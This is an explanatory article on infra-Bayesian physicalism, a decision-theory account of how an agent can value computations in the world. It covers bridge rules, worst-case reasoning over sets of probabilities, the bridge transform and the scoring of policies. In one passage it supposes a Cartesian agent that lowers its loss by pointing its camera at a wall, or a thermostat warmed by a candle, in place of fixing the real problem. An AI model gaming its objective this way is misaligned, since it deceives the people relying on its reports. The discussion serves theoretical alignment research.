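# Infra-Bayesian physicalism as an account of agency and of which computations an agent values

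## Agents defined by their observations, and beliefs held as sets of probabilities

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a theory about what makes something an agent and what an agent's preferences can be about. It belongs to decision theory, the study of rational choice. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed it in November 2021. In their theory, an agent is a program that ranks possible worlds by the computations those worlds run, including computations whose results the agent never sees. Most formal models of choice instead start with an agent that takes in observations, sends out actions and has preferences about the record of both.

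The theory grew out of infra-Bayesianism, a framework for acting under uncertainty that Kosoy and Appel had published online in late 2020. Kosoy was then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of advanced AI. The two published physicalism as a long post on the forum LessWrong, with the proofs in two companion posts, and used only finite sets to simplify the mathematics. A few months later, Kosoy gave a plainer account in an interview with Filan for the podcast AXRP, *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, April 2025), with mathematics by Kosoy, revised the theory in one important respect.

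### The Cartesian agent

In the usual model, a fixed boundary separates an agent from its environment. The agent sends actions across the boundary and receives observations from the other side. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* calls a finite sequence of action-observation pairs a history. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. A loss assigns each history a number, which the agent tries to make small. Many writers instead use a reward or a utility, which is the loss with its sign flipped, so the agent tries to make it large. An agent of this kind is called a Cartesian agent, after Descartes's division between mind and matter.

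A thermostat, for example, reads a temperature, switches the heating on or off, and reads again. Its loss might be the number of readings below 18 degrees, a quantity defined without reference to the room.

The standard example at the other end of the scale is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives simpler ones more weight, using the Solomonoff prior. If a universal computer's program were written by coin flips, any particular program of *n* bits would turn up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's weight. AIXI picks the actions with the highest expected reward across these environments and drops the environments that its observations contradict.

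Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), compare such an agent to a man named Alexei playing a video game. Alexei interacts with the game only through the screen and controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not part of the game. AIXI is likewise outside the environments it considers. It is uncomputable and they are all computable, so it has more computational power than anything it reasons about.

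### Bridge rules and the covered camera

Physicists do not write their theories in terms of what anyone sees. Quantum field theory, for example, describes fields and does not specify what a camera will register when it turns two degrees to the left. A Cartesian agent that wants to use the theory therefore also needs a bridge rule, which specifies where in the physical world its observations and actions are found. The rule has to turn the state of some fields into pixel values and the agent's motor commands into changes in the fields. Kosoy called it "monstrous" in the conversation with Filan. Demski and Garrabrant describe much the same device, which they call a bridging hypothesis, but they are not sure it is the right structure at all, and they remark that babies do not seem to learn this way.

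The extra length also distorts what the agent believes. In Kosoy's example, someone throws a towel over the agent's camera, so that every pixel goes black for the first time. Beforehand, the agent might hold two hypotheses. One is ordinary physics plus the bridge rule. The other adds that once every pixel is black, the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, takes a different value. A physicist would reject the second hypothesis at once. For the Cartesian agent it is nearly as plausible as the first, because "every pixel is black" is very short to state in the language of the agent's own observations.

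If the rider adds ten bits, to take an illustrative figure, the strange hypothesis starts with 1/1,024 of the weight of the ordinary one. The two make identical predictions until the towel lands, so past experience cannot have changed that ratio. As the towel approaches, the agent gives odds of about a thousand to one against a change in the laws of nature, and many other ten-bit riders would start with the same weight. In the language of physics, the same rider would have to pick out one particular camera from all the matter there is, which would take many more bits and make its weight negligible. The Cartesian hypothesis already contains that description in its bridge rule, so the rider can use it without adding those bits.

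Ogren calls this the problem of privilege and reports that solving it was the main motive for the physicalist theory. How serious the problem is depends on the stakes. After a single harmless blackout, the agent would lose most of its fear of towels. But there will always be simple patterns of observation it has not yet met, and it cannot test them all in advance, especially those that come with an irreversible action. Even if bridge rules are easy to learn, as defenders of the Cartesian picture reply, the agent still has to act before it has seen the next such pattern.

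People favour the theory of evolution partly because it explains how they came to exist. A Cartesian agent cannot favour a theory for this reason, since its hypotheses begin with its first observation and take its existence for granted.

### Losses on what nobody observes

The second problem concerns preferences, whereas the towel example concerned beliefs. A loss defined on histories depends on the outside world only through the agent's observations, but people also care about things they never observe. Holding a candle under the thermostat, for example, reduces its loss to zero while the room freezes. Kosoy gave Filan the example of a person suffering out of sight. Another was the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine whose only aim is that there be many paperclips, presumably including ones it can't observe. If a Cartesian agent's loss rises whenever its camera shows someone in pain,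 it can reduce that loss as effectively by pointing the camera at a wall as by helping.

A Cartesian theorist can try to repair this, for instance by having the agent infer the hidden state of its environment and defining the loss on that state. Ogren grants that work along these lines has made substantial progress. Comparing agents is still difficult, though. The loss of an agent with a camera is ultimately a function of images, while that of an agent with a microphone is a function of sounds. Because these functions have different domains, the model has no direct way to state that both agents want the same thing. Ogren regards this as a serious obstacle to saying what it would mean for a machine's aims to match a person's. The physicalist remedy is to define every agent's loss on a common domain that does not refer to any agent's senses.

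### Sets of probabilities and the worst case

Physicalism also requires a different form of belief. A Bayesian agent gives every possibility a single probability. Kosoy and Appel allow for Knightian uncertainty (named after the economist Frank Knight), to which the agent attaches no single probability. The agent represents this uncertainty by a set of probability distributions and judges each option by the distribution in the set that is worst for that option. In an earlier interview with Filan, from March 2021, Kosoy gave the simplest case, an event whose probability is an interval such as 0.3 to 0.45. Decision theorists and economists were already using this idea, under the name of imprecise probability, before Kosoy and Appel brought it into the theory of learning agents.

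For example, a farmer applying the rule has hay drying in a field and knows only that the probability of rain, *p*, is between 0.3 and 0.6. If she leaves the hay out, she loses 10 in rain and nothing in dry weather, so her expected loss is 10*p*. If she brings it in early, she loses 5 in dry weather but only 4 in rain, because hay is then scarcer and sells for more. Her expected loss is then 4*p* + 5(1 − *p*), which is 5 − *p*.

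| Action | Expected loss at *p* = 0.3 | Expected loss at *p* = 0.6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the hay out | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Bring it in | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

The rule is to choose the policy with the smallest worst-case expected loss, so she brings the hay in. The worst probability differs between the rows because rain is worse if she leaves the hay out, while dry weather is worse if she brings it in. If she had used the midpoint, *p* = 0.45, the expected losses would have been 4.5 for leaving the hay out and 4.55 for bringing it in, and she would have left it out. The worst-case rule guarantees that her expected loss is no more than 4.7 for any *p* in the interval. But if *p* is really 0.3, her expected loss is 1.7 higher than if she had left the hay out.

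In both interviews, Filan asked Kosoy why an agent shouldn't just average over the set. She answered that an average is itself a single distribution, which gives guarantees only for worlds that resemble it. For example, a world might consist of an endless string of bits, where the odd-numbered bits follow a simple pattern and the even-numbered bits follow no pattern the agent can work out. A Bayesian must assign probabilities to the even bits too, and might treat them as fair coin flips. If two-thirds of them turn out to be zero, this wrong guess may prevent the agent from learning the pattern in the odd bits. A set of distributions can express that pattern without committing the agent to any particular probabilities for the even bits.

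For technical reasons the theory works with something slightly looser than a probability distribution. A contribution on a finite set *X* is a function θ that gives each member of *X* a number between 0 and 1, where the numbers add up to at most 1. An ultracontribution Θ is a non-empty set of contributions that satisfies three further conditions. It is closed, meaning that it includes its own limit points; it is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member; and if it contains a contribution it contains every smaller one too. The loss *L* that an agent expects under Θ is the worst case over its members:

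Θ(*L*) = max over θ in Θ of Σₓ θ(*x*) *L*(*x*)

The agent treats every contribution in the set as possible and none as more likely than another. For intuition, Ogren advises readers to think of an arbitrary set of contributions and not worry about the conditions.

For the farmer, a contribution is a pair of numbers, one for rain and one for dry weather. Her ultracontribution contains (0.3, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.4), everything on the line between them, and everything smaller, such as (0.3, 0.4). That last pair adds up to only 0.7, and the missing 0.3 counts as no loss. Its expected loss is therefore 3.0 for leaving the hay out and 3.2 for bringing it in, both below the worst cases in the table. As long as losses are never negative, the smaller contributions cannot change her decision.

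Contributions matter when the farmer wants to suppose something. Kosoy explained to Filan that, to suppose an event does not happen, the agent keeps only the contributions that give the event probability zero. The farmer might ask what follows if it stays dry. Her original interval contains no distribution with *p* = 0, so ordinary distributions would leave her nothing to reason from. The ultracontribution still contains (0, 0.7) and everything beneath it. An agent will need the same operation to ask "what if my own program gave this output?"

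An agent of this kind assumes the worst only about what each hypothesis leaves open. As Kosoy described it to Filan, each hypothesis is a set, and the agent may spread ordinary probabilities over several hypotheses. It finds the worst case within each one, then averages these worst cases using those probabilities. Suppose the farmer gives even odds to the hypothesis above and to a rival forecast on which *p* is exactly 0.2. Leaving the hay out now scores (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and bringing it in scores (4.7 + 4.8)/2 = 4.75. Lower scores are better, so she leaves it out.

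### Why an agent inside the world cannot model all of it

Proponents argue that a theory of agency should require this approach, not just allow it as a sensible precaution, because an agent that is part of the world has no alternative. Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who acts in real life. Emmy is part of her environment and therefore smaller than it, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it in her head. Bayesian reasoning starts with a set of complete candidate worlds and eliminates those that observation refutes, but Emmy cannot hold even one complete candidate.

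Kosoy gave Filan two versions of the argument. The first is a paradox of self-reference, in which an agent with a perfect model of itself could read the model's prediction of its next action and then do something different. The second concerns computing power. An agent has to do its calculations with all of its hypotheses, so each hypothesis must require less computation than the agent does, and the hypothesis space can't contain the agent itself. A world that contains the agent requires at least as much computation as the agent, so the hypothesis space can't contain the true world either. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a 2025 introduction to infra-Bayesianism, calls this limit irreflexivity. Cartesian agents can avoid it in theory, because the boundary lets the theorist assume an environment simpler than the agent. Without the boundary, the theorist can't make that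 assumption.

Leaving the truth off the list of hypotheses sometimes does little harm. The same introduction describes a learner who watches a sequence of coin flips and assumes the coin has some fixed but unknown bias. If the flips in fact alternate strictly between heads and tails, the learner settles on a probability of one half, which is wrong about the mechanism but harmless as an approximation. The learner does worse if the flips come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on). After 31 flips it has seen 21 heads, and the standard estimate for the next flip, (21 + 1)/(31 + 2), gives heads a probability of two-thirds. The next 32 flips are all tails. By the end of them the learner leans about as far towards tails, and 64 heads follow. It never settles on a useful approximation, and it stays wrong for longer each time.

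The problem is worse when the part of the world that the agent fails to model is itself modelling the agent. In another example from the introduction, an expert predictor named Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and chooses which to ask. The other player may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 or losing $1, or may decline. Bob, a Bayesian, holds one distribution over the answers and Omega's choice, and assumes his bet affects neither. He expects to gain five cents from each bet, so he bets. Omega foresees how he would answer both questions and asks one he would get wrong, if there is one. If the questions are independent, he is right about both only a quarter of the time, so his average result is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1, a loss of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid's belief is the set of all the distributions Bob might have picked. Every way of betting has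 a negative worst-case expected value over that set, and declining is worth exactly zero, so she declines.

Bob could avoid the problem by believing that his bet affects the outcome. The introduction treats this as an odd causal structure to believe in, but it is arguably correct when Omega is involved. To use it, however, Bob would need a model of how Omega predicts him, which Ingrid does not need, and a player whom Omega can model completely is unlikely to be able to model Omega in return.

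None of this proves that sets of probabilities and worst-case reasoning are the only solution. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a Bayesian whose list of hypotheses omits the truth keeps one useful guarantee: its predictions never fall behind those of any hypothesis on the list by more than a fixed amount, which depends on that hypothesis's initial weight. It may lose nearly every other guarantee, including that its probabilities will be calibrated and that its beliefs will eventually stop oscillating. Other proposals for reasoners with limited computing power include logical induction, which Garrabrant helped to develop.

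A reader of the 2025 introduction questioned irreflexivity because a learner can sometimes identify a rule it could never feasibly run. Suppose a rule assigns a number to any network of points, and the number is either the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to one another or the size of the largest group with no links at all. Both are intractable to compute in general, but the learner can ask for the number for a fully linked network of *n* points. If the answer is *n*, the rule is the first one, and if the answer is 1, it is the second. A respondent under the same post conceded the point but called such cases contrived. The respondent found it extremely implausible that a hypothesis class could be one that people could actually write down and a machine could feasibly learn, and also contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right about the universe, though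 it rests on a judgement of plausibility rather than a theorem.

Demski and Garrabrant add the qualification that a small agent might know the true laws of physics and the initial state of the world, since those could be short, and still be unable to work out most of what follows from them. It would then be ignorant of the outputs of computations rather than the facts of physics. A standard Bayesian can't be in this position, because it is supposed to know every consequence of its beliefs. Kosoy and Appel start from this position. Their agent has Knightian uncertainty about what programs output, so it can suppose one output and then another and ask whether the physical world would look different. An operation they call the bridge transform uses the answer to determine which programs the world is running.

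## How the theory says which computations a universe runs

A pocket calculator working out 7 × 9 runs a multiplication, and a brick does not. Kosoy and Appel needed a test that distinguishes the two without a prior list of which physical parts stand for which numbers, since such a list would be another bridge rule. As Kosoy put it to Filan, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. If the answer to 7 × 9 were 42, the calculator would display 42, but the brick would be unchanged.

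### Computational universes and manifest facts

A computational universe, written γ, assigns an output to every program under consideration, and Γ is the set of all such assignments. With ten programs that each output one bit, Γ has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 members. If one of the programs multiplies 7 by 9, its output might be 63 in one γ, 42 in another and 16 in a third. Nearly every member of Γ gives at least one program the wrong output, and an agent with limited computing power can rule out only those whose errors it can check.

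Some programs never halt and so have no output, but every γ assigns them one. Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel had worried about this at first, then realized that it does no harm because no observation could contradict the assigned output. The agent stays uncertain about that output.

The physical world rules out some computational universes, and the rest form a set α, the manifest facts. Ogren again uses the product 7 × 9 as an example. If every γ in α gives 63, the physical universe counts as computing 7 × 9 somewhere, perhaps in a calculator, in somebody's head or in 63 objects laid out in a 7-by-9 grid. If one member of α gives 16 and another gives 42, then nothing physical depends on the answer, and the physical universe contains no such calculator, head or grid. As the grid example shows, a computation can count even if nobody designed it or reads off the result.

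A smaller α means that physics settles more. If α is the whole of Γ, the universe runs nothing, and if α has a single member, the universe runs everything. Many cases in between don't reduce to a list of running programs. With two one-bit programs, Γ has four members, written here as 00, 01, 10 and 11:

| α | What the physical world settles |
|---|---|
| {00, 01, 10, 11} | Nothing |
| {00, 01} | The first program outputs 0; the second program's output stays open |
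| {00, 11} | The two programs give the same output, but not which output |
| {00} | Both programs output 0 |

In the third row, the universe realizes neither program but still determines a fact about them. Similarly, when a single program has many possible outputs, the universe can determine part of its output without the rest. If some large product ends in 0 everywhere in α but its other digits vary, the universe has computed the last digit without computing the product. Kosoy and Appel call such cases entanglement and partial realization. Because of these cases, they define the theory with α and treat "which programs are running" as a convenient approximation.

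The world must be consistent with the actual computational universe, so γ must belong to α. The set of all pairs (γ, α) with γ in α is elΓ. For a single one-bit program it has four members: (0, {0}), (1, {1}), (0, {0, 1}) and (1, {0, 1}). In the pair (0, {0}), the program outputs 0 and the universe runs it. In (0, {0, 1}), the program's mathematical output is still 0, but nothing in the world depends on it.

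### A joint belief about programs and physics

A physicalist hypothesis consists of a finite set Φ of physical states, each a possible history of the whole universe, and a belief Θ about which computational universes go with which physical states. Formally, Θ is an ultracontribution on pairs (γ, *x*), where γ is a computational universe and *x* is a state in Φ, and it must contain at least one full probability distribution. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one may describe the world in terms of tennis balls and people while another uses quantum fields. Neither description has to include a camera or an agent.

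The most important part of Θ is the connection between its two halves. Someone who starts a program on a computer may not know what it will output or what number will appear on the screen, but still be sure that the two will match. Kosoy also calls this connection entanglement, and in her account it carries all the information about which programs are running.

Filan asked how much of the connection between programs and physics a theorist has to specify by hand. Kosoy replied that the theorist specifies none of it, because the agent starts with a very broad prior and relies on evidence to favour the right hypotheses. Some of these hypotheses connect programs to physics in one way, some in another and some not at all. The theorist therefore does not have to write a dictionary from circuits to programs, but the theory depends heavily on the prior, which should favour simple hypotheses. Kosoy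 acknowledged that the 2021 work did not define such a prior, though she thought one would not be hard to construct by analogy with Solomonoff's.

### The bridge transform

The bridge transform takes a belief Θ about pairs (γ, *x*) and produces a belief Br(Θ) about triples (γ, α, *x*). Br(Θ) is again a set of contributions. A contribution θ on triples belongs to it if and only if

- supp θ ⊆ elΓ × Φ, and
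- for every function *s* from Γ to Γ, pr χ (*s* × id)∗ θ ∈ Θ.

The support condition allows θ to give weight to a triple only when γ is in α, so the physical world never rules out the true computational universe.

The operations in the rewriting condition apply from right to left. For any rule *s* that replaces computational universes with others, (*s* × id)∗ changes γ to *s*(γ) in each triple and leaves α and *x* unchanged. Next, χ deletes the weight on every triple whose new γ is outside α. Finally, pr drops α, leaving weights on pairs (γ, *x*). The result must be a contribution that Θ already contained. So if the outputs of programs are altered in any way that stays inside α, the agent must still regard the result as possible. If it doesn't, then something physical did distinguish the members of α, and α was too large.

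For the permitted rule that changes nothing, the condition is that dropping α from any member of Br(Θ) gives a member of Θ. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I*, the first of the two companion posts, proves that every member of Θ can be obtained this way. The transform therefore adds claims about what physics settles and leaves the agent's beliefs about γ and *x* unchanged.

Suppose a program outputs 1 if 13,872,901,381 is a prime number and 0 if it isn't, and an agent has not checked which. A lamp on a box shows green or red. According to one hypothesis, the lamp shows green if the output is 0 and red if it is 1. If the lamp showed green while the world left the output open, the triple would be (0, {0, 1}, green). This triple fails the rewriting condition because changing the output to 1 keeps it inside {0, 1} but yields the pair (1, green), which the hypothesis excludes. Only (0,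 {0}, green) and (1, {1}, red) pass, and in both the universe runs the program.

If the lamp shows green whatever the program outputs, the triple (0, {0, 1}, green) now passes. The hypothesis allows both (0, green) and (1, green), so the program may well not be running.

### A lamp that depends on the program only partly

The connection is usually looser than that. Suppose output 0 makes the lamp green with probability 0.9, while output 1 makes it green with probability 0.4. The agent knows these probabilities but has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output.

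| | Green | Red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Output 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Overlap (the smaller figure in each column) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Output 0, less the overlap | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Output 1, less the overlap | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are, and equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For the lamp it is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5, which is also 1 minus the overlap. Kosoy and Appel prove, as Proposition 2.6, that in a case like this the highest possible probability that the program is unrealized is 1 minus the distance. That is 0.5 here, so the universe runs the program with probability at least 0.5.

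The overlap enters through the rewriting condition. Consider the following contribution, in which the true output is 0:

- weight 0.5 on (0, {0}, green), where the universe runs the program;
- weight 0.4 on (0, {0, 1}, green) and 0.1 on (0, {0, 1}, red), where it does not.

Left unaltered, this contribution gives green 0.9 and red 0.1 for output 0, as it should. If *s* changes the output to 1, the weight of 0.5 lands outside {0} and disappears, leaving 0.4 on (1, green) and 0.1 on (1, red). The hypothesis gives green 0.4 and red 0.6 for output 1, and since an ultracontribution contains everything smaller than its members, the remainder is in Θ. The contribution therefore passes, with a total of 0.5 on the program being unrealized. This step requires the looser notion of belief, because a set of ordinary distributions, each adding up to exactly 1, could not contain a remainder that adds up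 to 0.5.

No contribution can do better. If a contribution put 0.5 instead of 0.4 on the lamp being green with the program unrealized, changing every output to 1 would leave at least 0.5 on (1, green), but nothing in Θ gives that pair more than 0.4. Changing every output to 0 limits the red part to 0.1 in the same way. The proof in the companion post applies this argument to each physical outcome separately, always changing the outputs to the one that makes the outcome less likely. The resulting limits add up to the overlap.

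One way to picture the result is a box that first tosses a fair coin. On heads, it shows green if the program outputs 0 and red if it outputs 1. On tails, it shows green with probability 0.8 regardless of the program's output. The probability of green is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 for output 0 and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for output 1, exactly as in the table. Kosoy and Appel also show that no box of this kind can use the program's output less than half the time and still produce these figures.

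Both colours are possible with both outputs, so the lamp would settle nothing under a cruder test based only on what each colour rules out. The bridge transform also accounts for how likely each colour is.

### Why ordinary probabilities make every program run

This method does not work if the agent assigns a single probability to each output. Kosoy illustrates this by asking whether the universe is running 2 + 2. Under a Bayesian hypothesis, the answer is always yes.

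An agent that is certain that 2 + 2 = 4 gives no weight to any computational universe γ in which 2 + 2 = 5. If α contained such a γ, the rewriting condition would move weight onto it, and the result would not be in Θ. So α can contain only computational universes in which 2 + 2 = 4, and the universe counts as running 2 + 2 even if it is otherwise empty.

The result hardly changes if the agent is uncertain about the program's output. In the example of the lamp that always shows green, if the agent gives each output probability 0.5, a contribution that leaves the program wholly unrealized would put 0.5 on (0, {0, 1}, green) and 0.5 on (1, {0, 1}, green). Changing every output to 0 would then put a weight of 1 on (0, green), where the belief allows only 0.5, so the contribution fails. A contribution can pass if it gives up some of its total weight. Leaving the program unrealized with weight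 *u* means giving up at least *u*, and the weight given up counts as no loss. In every full probability distribution in Br(Θ), the universe runs the program, although the lamp shows green whatever the program outputs. Kosoy says that "more or less" all programs run on such a hypothesis, presumably hedging because of the incomplete contributions.

Knightian uncertainty removes this difficulty. The hypothesis contains one contribution that puts the full weight of 1 on (0, green) and another that puts it on (1, green), so changing one output into the other never produces anything the agent had excluded. The agent therefore needs Knightian uncertainty about a program's output before it can ask whether the world depends on that output.

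On this account, the universe counts as settling every claim about programs that a hypothesis contains. But a hypothesis looks like a record of what one agent happens to know, so what the universe computes seems to depend on that agent's knowledge. Kosoy and Appel raise this objection and reply that the agent is part of the universe, so once it has learned that 2 + 2 = 4, its own physical state does depend on the fact. Another agent that knows this one to be a rational physicalist would have to agree. The reply is convincing for a universe in which someone has learned the sum, but less so for the empty universe above, where the sum counts as computed only because the person describing that universe knows the answer. Kosoy and Appel leave the question open and suggest looking for theorems on when two physicalist agents must agree.

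### Any program might be running

The always-green lamp has one more triple to test, (0, {0}, green), in which the universe does run the program. Changing the program's output to 1 puts the output outside {0}, so the triple loses all its weight. That leaves the contribution with no weight anywhere, which belongs to every ultracontribution, so the triple passes. Br(Θ) therefore includes the possibility that the universe runs the program, even though the lamp doesn't depend on it.

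Proposition 2.4 generalizes this. If a contribution is in Br(Θ), moving some of its weight from triples (γ, α, *x*) to triples (γ, α′, *x*), where α′ is a smaller set that still contains γ, gives another contribution in Br(Θ). A set with this property is called downward closed. A smaller α makes the rewriting condition easier to meet because more of the altered triples fall outside α and are excluded from the test. In the extreme case, α shrinks to γ alone and the universe runs every program. The proof that Br(Θ) reproduces all of Θ uses this case, so every hypothesis allows it.

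The transform can therefore establish that a program is running, but it can never establish that one isn't. For the three lamps, the probability that the universe runs the program is:

| Lamp | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Green for 0, red for 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green with probability 0.9 for 0 and 0.4 for 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always green | 0 | 1 |

Kosoy told Filan that the size of the overlap determines the probability that the program runs, which is true of the "Lowest" column. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later application of the theory, has the same asymmetry in the probability that a universe contains an agent with a given record of observations. The highest such probability is always 1, so the paper's theorems are about the highest probability that the agent is absent. Since both probabilities are worst-case figures, they can add up to more than 1,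 as they do for the middle lamp (1 + 0.5).

The asymmetry also limits what such an agent can want, because it can never rule out that a program it dislikes is running.

### Refinement

Kosoy and Appel accept this because a more detailed description of the world could always reveal computations that the current one leaves out. Kosoy told Filan that an agent may describe the universe in terms of quantum fields, but for all it knows, a finer structure beneath them encodes any number of suffering people.

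Suppose the always-green lamp sits on a box containing a memory chip that stores the program's output. Under a hypothesis that describes only the colour of the light, the lowest probability that the program is running is 0. Under a finer hypothesis, whose Φ distinguishes the states of the chip, it is 1. The two don't conflict, because the coarse hypothesis allows for the program running. If it had ruled the program out, the finer hypothesis would have contradicted it.

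Proposition 2.10 states the requirement. Let *t* be the map that takes each fine-grained state to the coarse-grained state it belongs to. Then

(id × *t*)∗ Br(Θ) ⊆ Br((id × *t*)∗ Θ).

On the left, the agent applies the bridge transform to the detailed hypothesis and then forgets the detail, while on the right it forgets the detail before applying the transform. The right side allows every possibility that the left side allows, so more detail can narrow the agent's belief about which programs are running but can't overturn it.

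Extra detail does not change the belief about which computations are realized if the finer state depends on programs only through the coarser one. For example, adding a patch of dust to the description of the box reveals no new computation if the dust has nothing to do with the program.

An agent can also refine a hypothesis by ruling out possibilities while describing the world in the same terms. In that case, Proposition 2.9 shows that if Θ₁ ⊆ Θ₂, then Br(Θ₁) ⊆ Br(Θ₂). This holds because a contribution that passes the rewriting condition for Θ₁ yields members of Θ₁, which are also members of Θ₂.

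This property alone forces the one-sidedness. Suppose the agent with the always-green lamp starts out completely uncertain about the output and then adopts the narrower hypothesis that the output is 0. A known output counts as realized, so the narrower belief has α = {0}. By Proposition 2.9, the original belief must have contained that possibility too. A transform that can imply that a program is absent must therefore lack one of these properties, and the conservative bridge transform of 2025 does not satisfy Proposition 2.9.

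An ordinary scientist would also grant that a brick might conceal a computer, but would call it very improbable. Kosoy and Appel's agent can't assign a small probability to hidden structure that its hypothesis doesn't describe. It can only treat its uncertainty about that structure as Knightian, so it never rules a program out. This follows naturally from how the theory handles everything a hypothesis leaves out, but someone who doubts that approach will see the conclusion about bricks as another reason to doubt it.

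### How well supported the definition is

Kosoy and Appel say that they interpreted the two conditions in terms of freely altered outputs only after arriving at the definition, and that most of the definition's support comes from its mathematical behaviour. They do not claim to have derived the conditions from a prior idea of what computation is. Besides the refinement properties, they show that applying the transform again, with α as the physical state, gives the same answer as applying it once. They also show that if some programs' outputs are fixed functions of others', the theorist can leave those programs out and compute their outputs at the end. These are the results one would hope for, but they do not rule out other definitions with the same properties. In 2025 Ogren still listed as future work the task of finding a set of properties that singles out one transform.

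The rewriting condition allows any function *s* from Γ to Γ. Each member of Γ lists one output for every program, so *s* can alter the whole list at once, for example by changing one program's output only where another program outputs 1. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* remarks that allowing all such functions "doesn't feel fully principled". Its arguments mostly require only that, for any two members of Γ, some permitted function maps the first to the second, so its results might survive a more restrictive definition.

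For finite sets, a small change in Θ makes only a small change in Br(Θ), but for infinite sets Br(Θ) can also jump. Suppose the lamp has a continuous scale of brightness, and output 0 gives a brightness of exactly 0.5 while output 1 gives 0.5 + ε. If ε is above 0, however small, the two brightnesses differ, so the universe certainly runs the program. At ε = 0 it may not run it at all. Total variation distance depends on whether outcomes differ but not on how much, so a difference too small for any instrument to detect counts as much as the difference between green and red. Kosoy and Appel regret the jump and expect a weaker form of continuity to hold in the infinite case.

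### Combining several hypotheses

An agent will normally have many hypotheses, each with a prior probability, and merging them before checking which programs run can change the result. Suppose it gives even odds to two accounts of the box. In one, the lamp shows green for 0 and red for 1. In the other, the wires are crossed, so it shows red for 0 and green for 1. The universe runs the program on either account. But if the agent first merges the two accounts into a single belief, that belief includes the possibility that the lamp is green with probability 0.5 whatever the output. Because the lamp's color doesn't depend on the output in that case, the program may count as unrealized.

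Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately. They then drop the physical states, which differ between hypotheses, and average the results using the prior probabilities to get a single belief on elΓ. They prove that this never loses information compared with merging the hypotheses before applying the transform. The two methods give the same answer if each physical state is labeled with the hypothesis it came from.

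## The physicalist definition of an agent

The averaged belief on elΓ covers every program under consideration, including the agent, which Kosoy and Appel call G. G takes a history of actions and observations as input and outputs the next action. Running G on a history *h* is therefore a computation, like 7 × 9, and G(*h*; γ) stands for the action that G takes on *h* according to γ.

An agent that knows its own code, G, can use this to check whether a hypothesis describes a universe that runs G. In the conversation with Filan, Kosoy gave the example of an agent that lifts either its left or its right hand when it sees a red room. If the physical world would look different depending on which hand G lifts on the input "red room", then the universe runs G on that input, and the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

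### How the agent scores a policy

To score a policy π, the agent supposes that G's outputs follow it. It keeps the part of its belief that agrees with π and finds the worst expected loss in what remains:

Lpol(π, ζ) = (Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) ∩ ⊤C(π))(*L*)

Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) is the averaged belief, where ζ is the prior over hypotheses. C(π) is the set of pairs (γ, α) that agree with π, and ⊤C(π) is complete Knightian uncertainty over that set. Intersecting Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) with ⊤C(π) keeps only the contributions that put no weight outside C(π), as when the farmer supposed that it would stay dry. The agent can find these contributions by deleting the weight that disagrees with π from each member of its belief. The worst-case expectation of *L* over them is Lpol, and the best policy is the one with the smallest Lpol.

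Suppose G must choose one of two machines to run a second program, P. The agent's loss is 10 if the universe does not run P and 0 if it does. A machine that works displays P's output. Machine A fails with probability 0.5. The agent knows only that machine B fails with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. The worst expected loss is 5 if G outputs "A" and 7 if G outputs "B", so the agent chooses A. The universe might also run P somewhere else, but that would only lower the loss, so it doesn't affect the worst case.

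The calculation depends on the agent having Knightian uncertainty about its own choice. If the agent instead gave "A" a probability of 0.9 and "B" a probability of 0.1, supposing "B" would delete nine-tenths of the weight, and deleted weight counts as no loss. B would have a loss of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 and A a loss of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the agent would prefer B only because it had not expected to choose it. If the agent were certain of choosing A, B would have a loss of 0, which is a perfect score. Kosoy calls this spurious perfect outcome Nirvana. With Knightian uncertainty, the belief contains a full distribution for each choice, so the full weight remains whichever choice the agent supposes.

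Formally, the agent never updates on what it sees. It chooses a whole policy in advance, as Kosoy explained to Filan, and evidence matters because it determines which hypotheses each part of the policy can affect. Suppose the agent assigns equal probability to two hypotheses. Under the first, the universe runs G only on "red room", and under the second, only on "green room". A policy's score is then the average of two losses, the first depending on its action in the red room and the second on its action in the green room. When the agent chooses its action for the red room, only the first hypothesis matters, so it acts as if it had seen red and discarded the second.

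### Which runs of G a policy answers for

Kosoy and Appel give two definitions of C(π). The naive one includes a pair (γ, α) only if G(*h*; γ) = π(*h*) for every history *h*. It resembles updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the policy that looks best before it observes anything and follows that policy everywhere. It also requires every run of G to follow the policy, including runs on memories of things that never happened.

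Their preferred version, Definition 1.5, is the "fair" one. In a given case (γ, α), a policy answers for a history *h* only if

- at every earlier step of *h*, with past *g* and recorded action *a*, all members γ′ of α give G(*g*; γ′) = *a*, and
- *h* is the start of some complete sequence of actions and observations that is consistent with γ.

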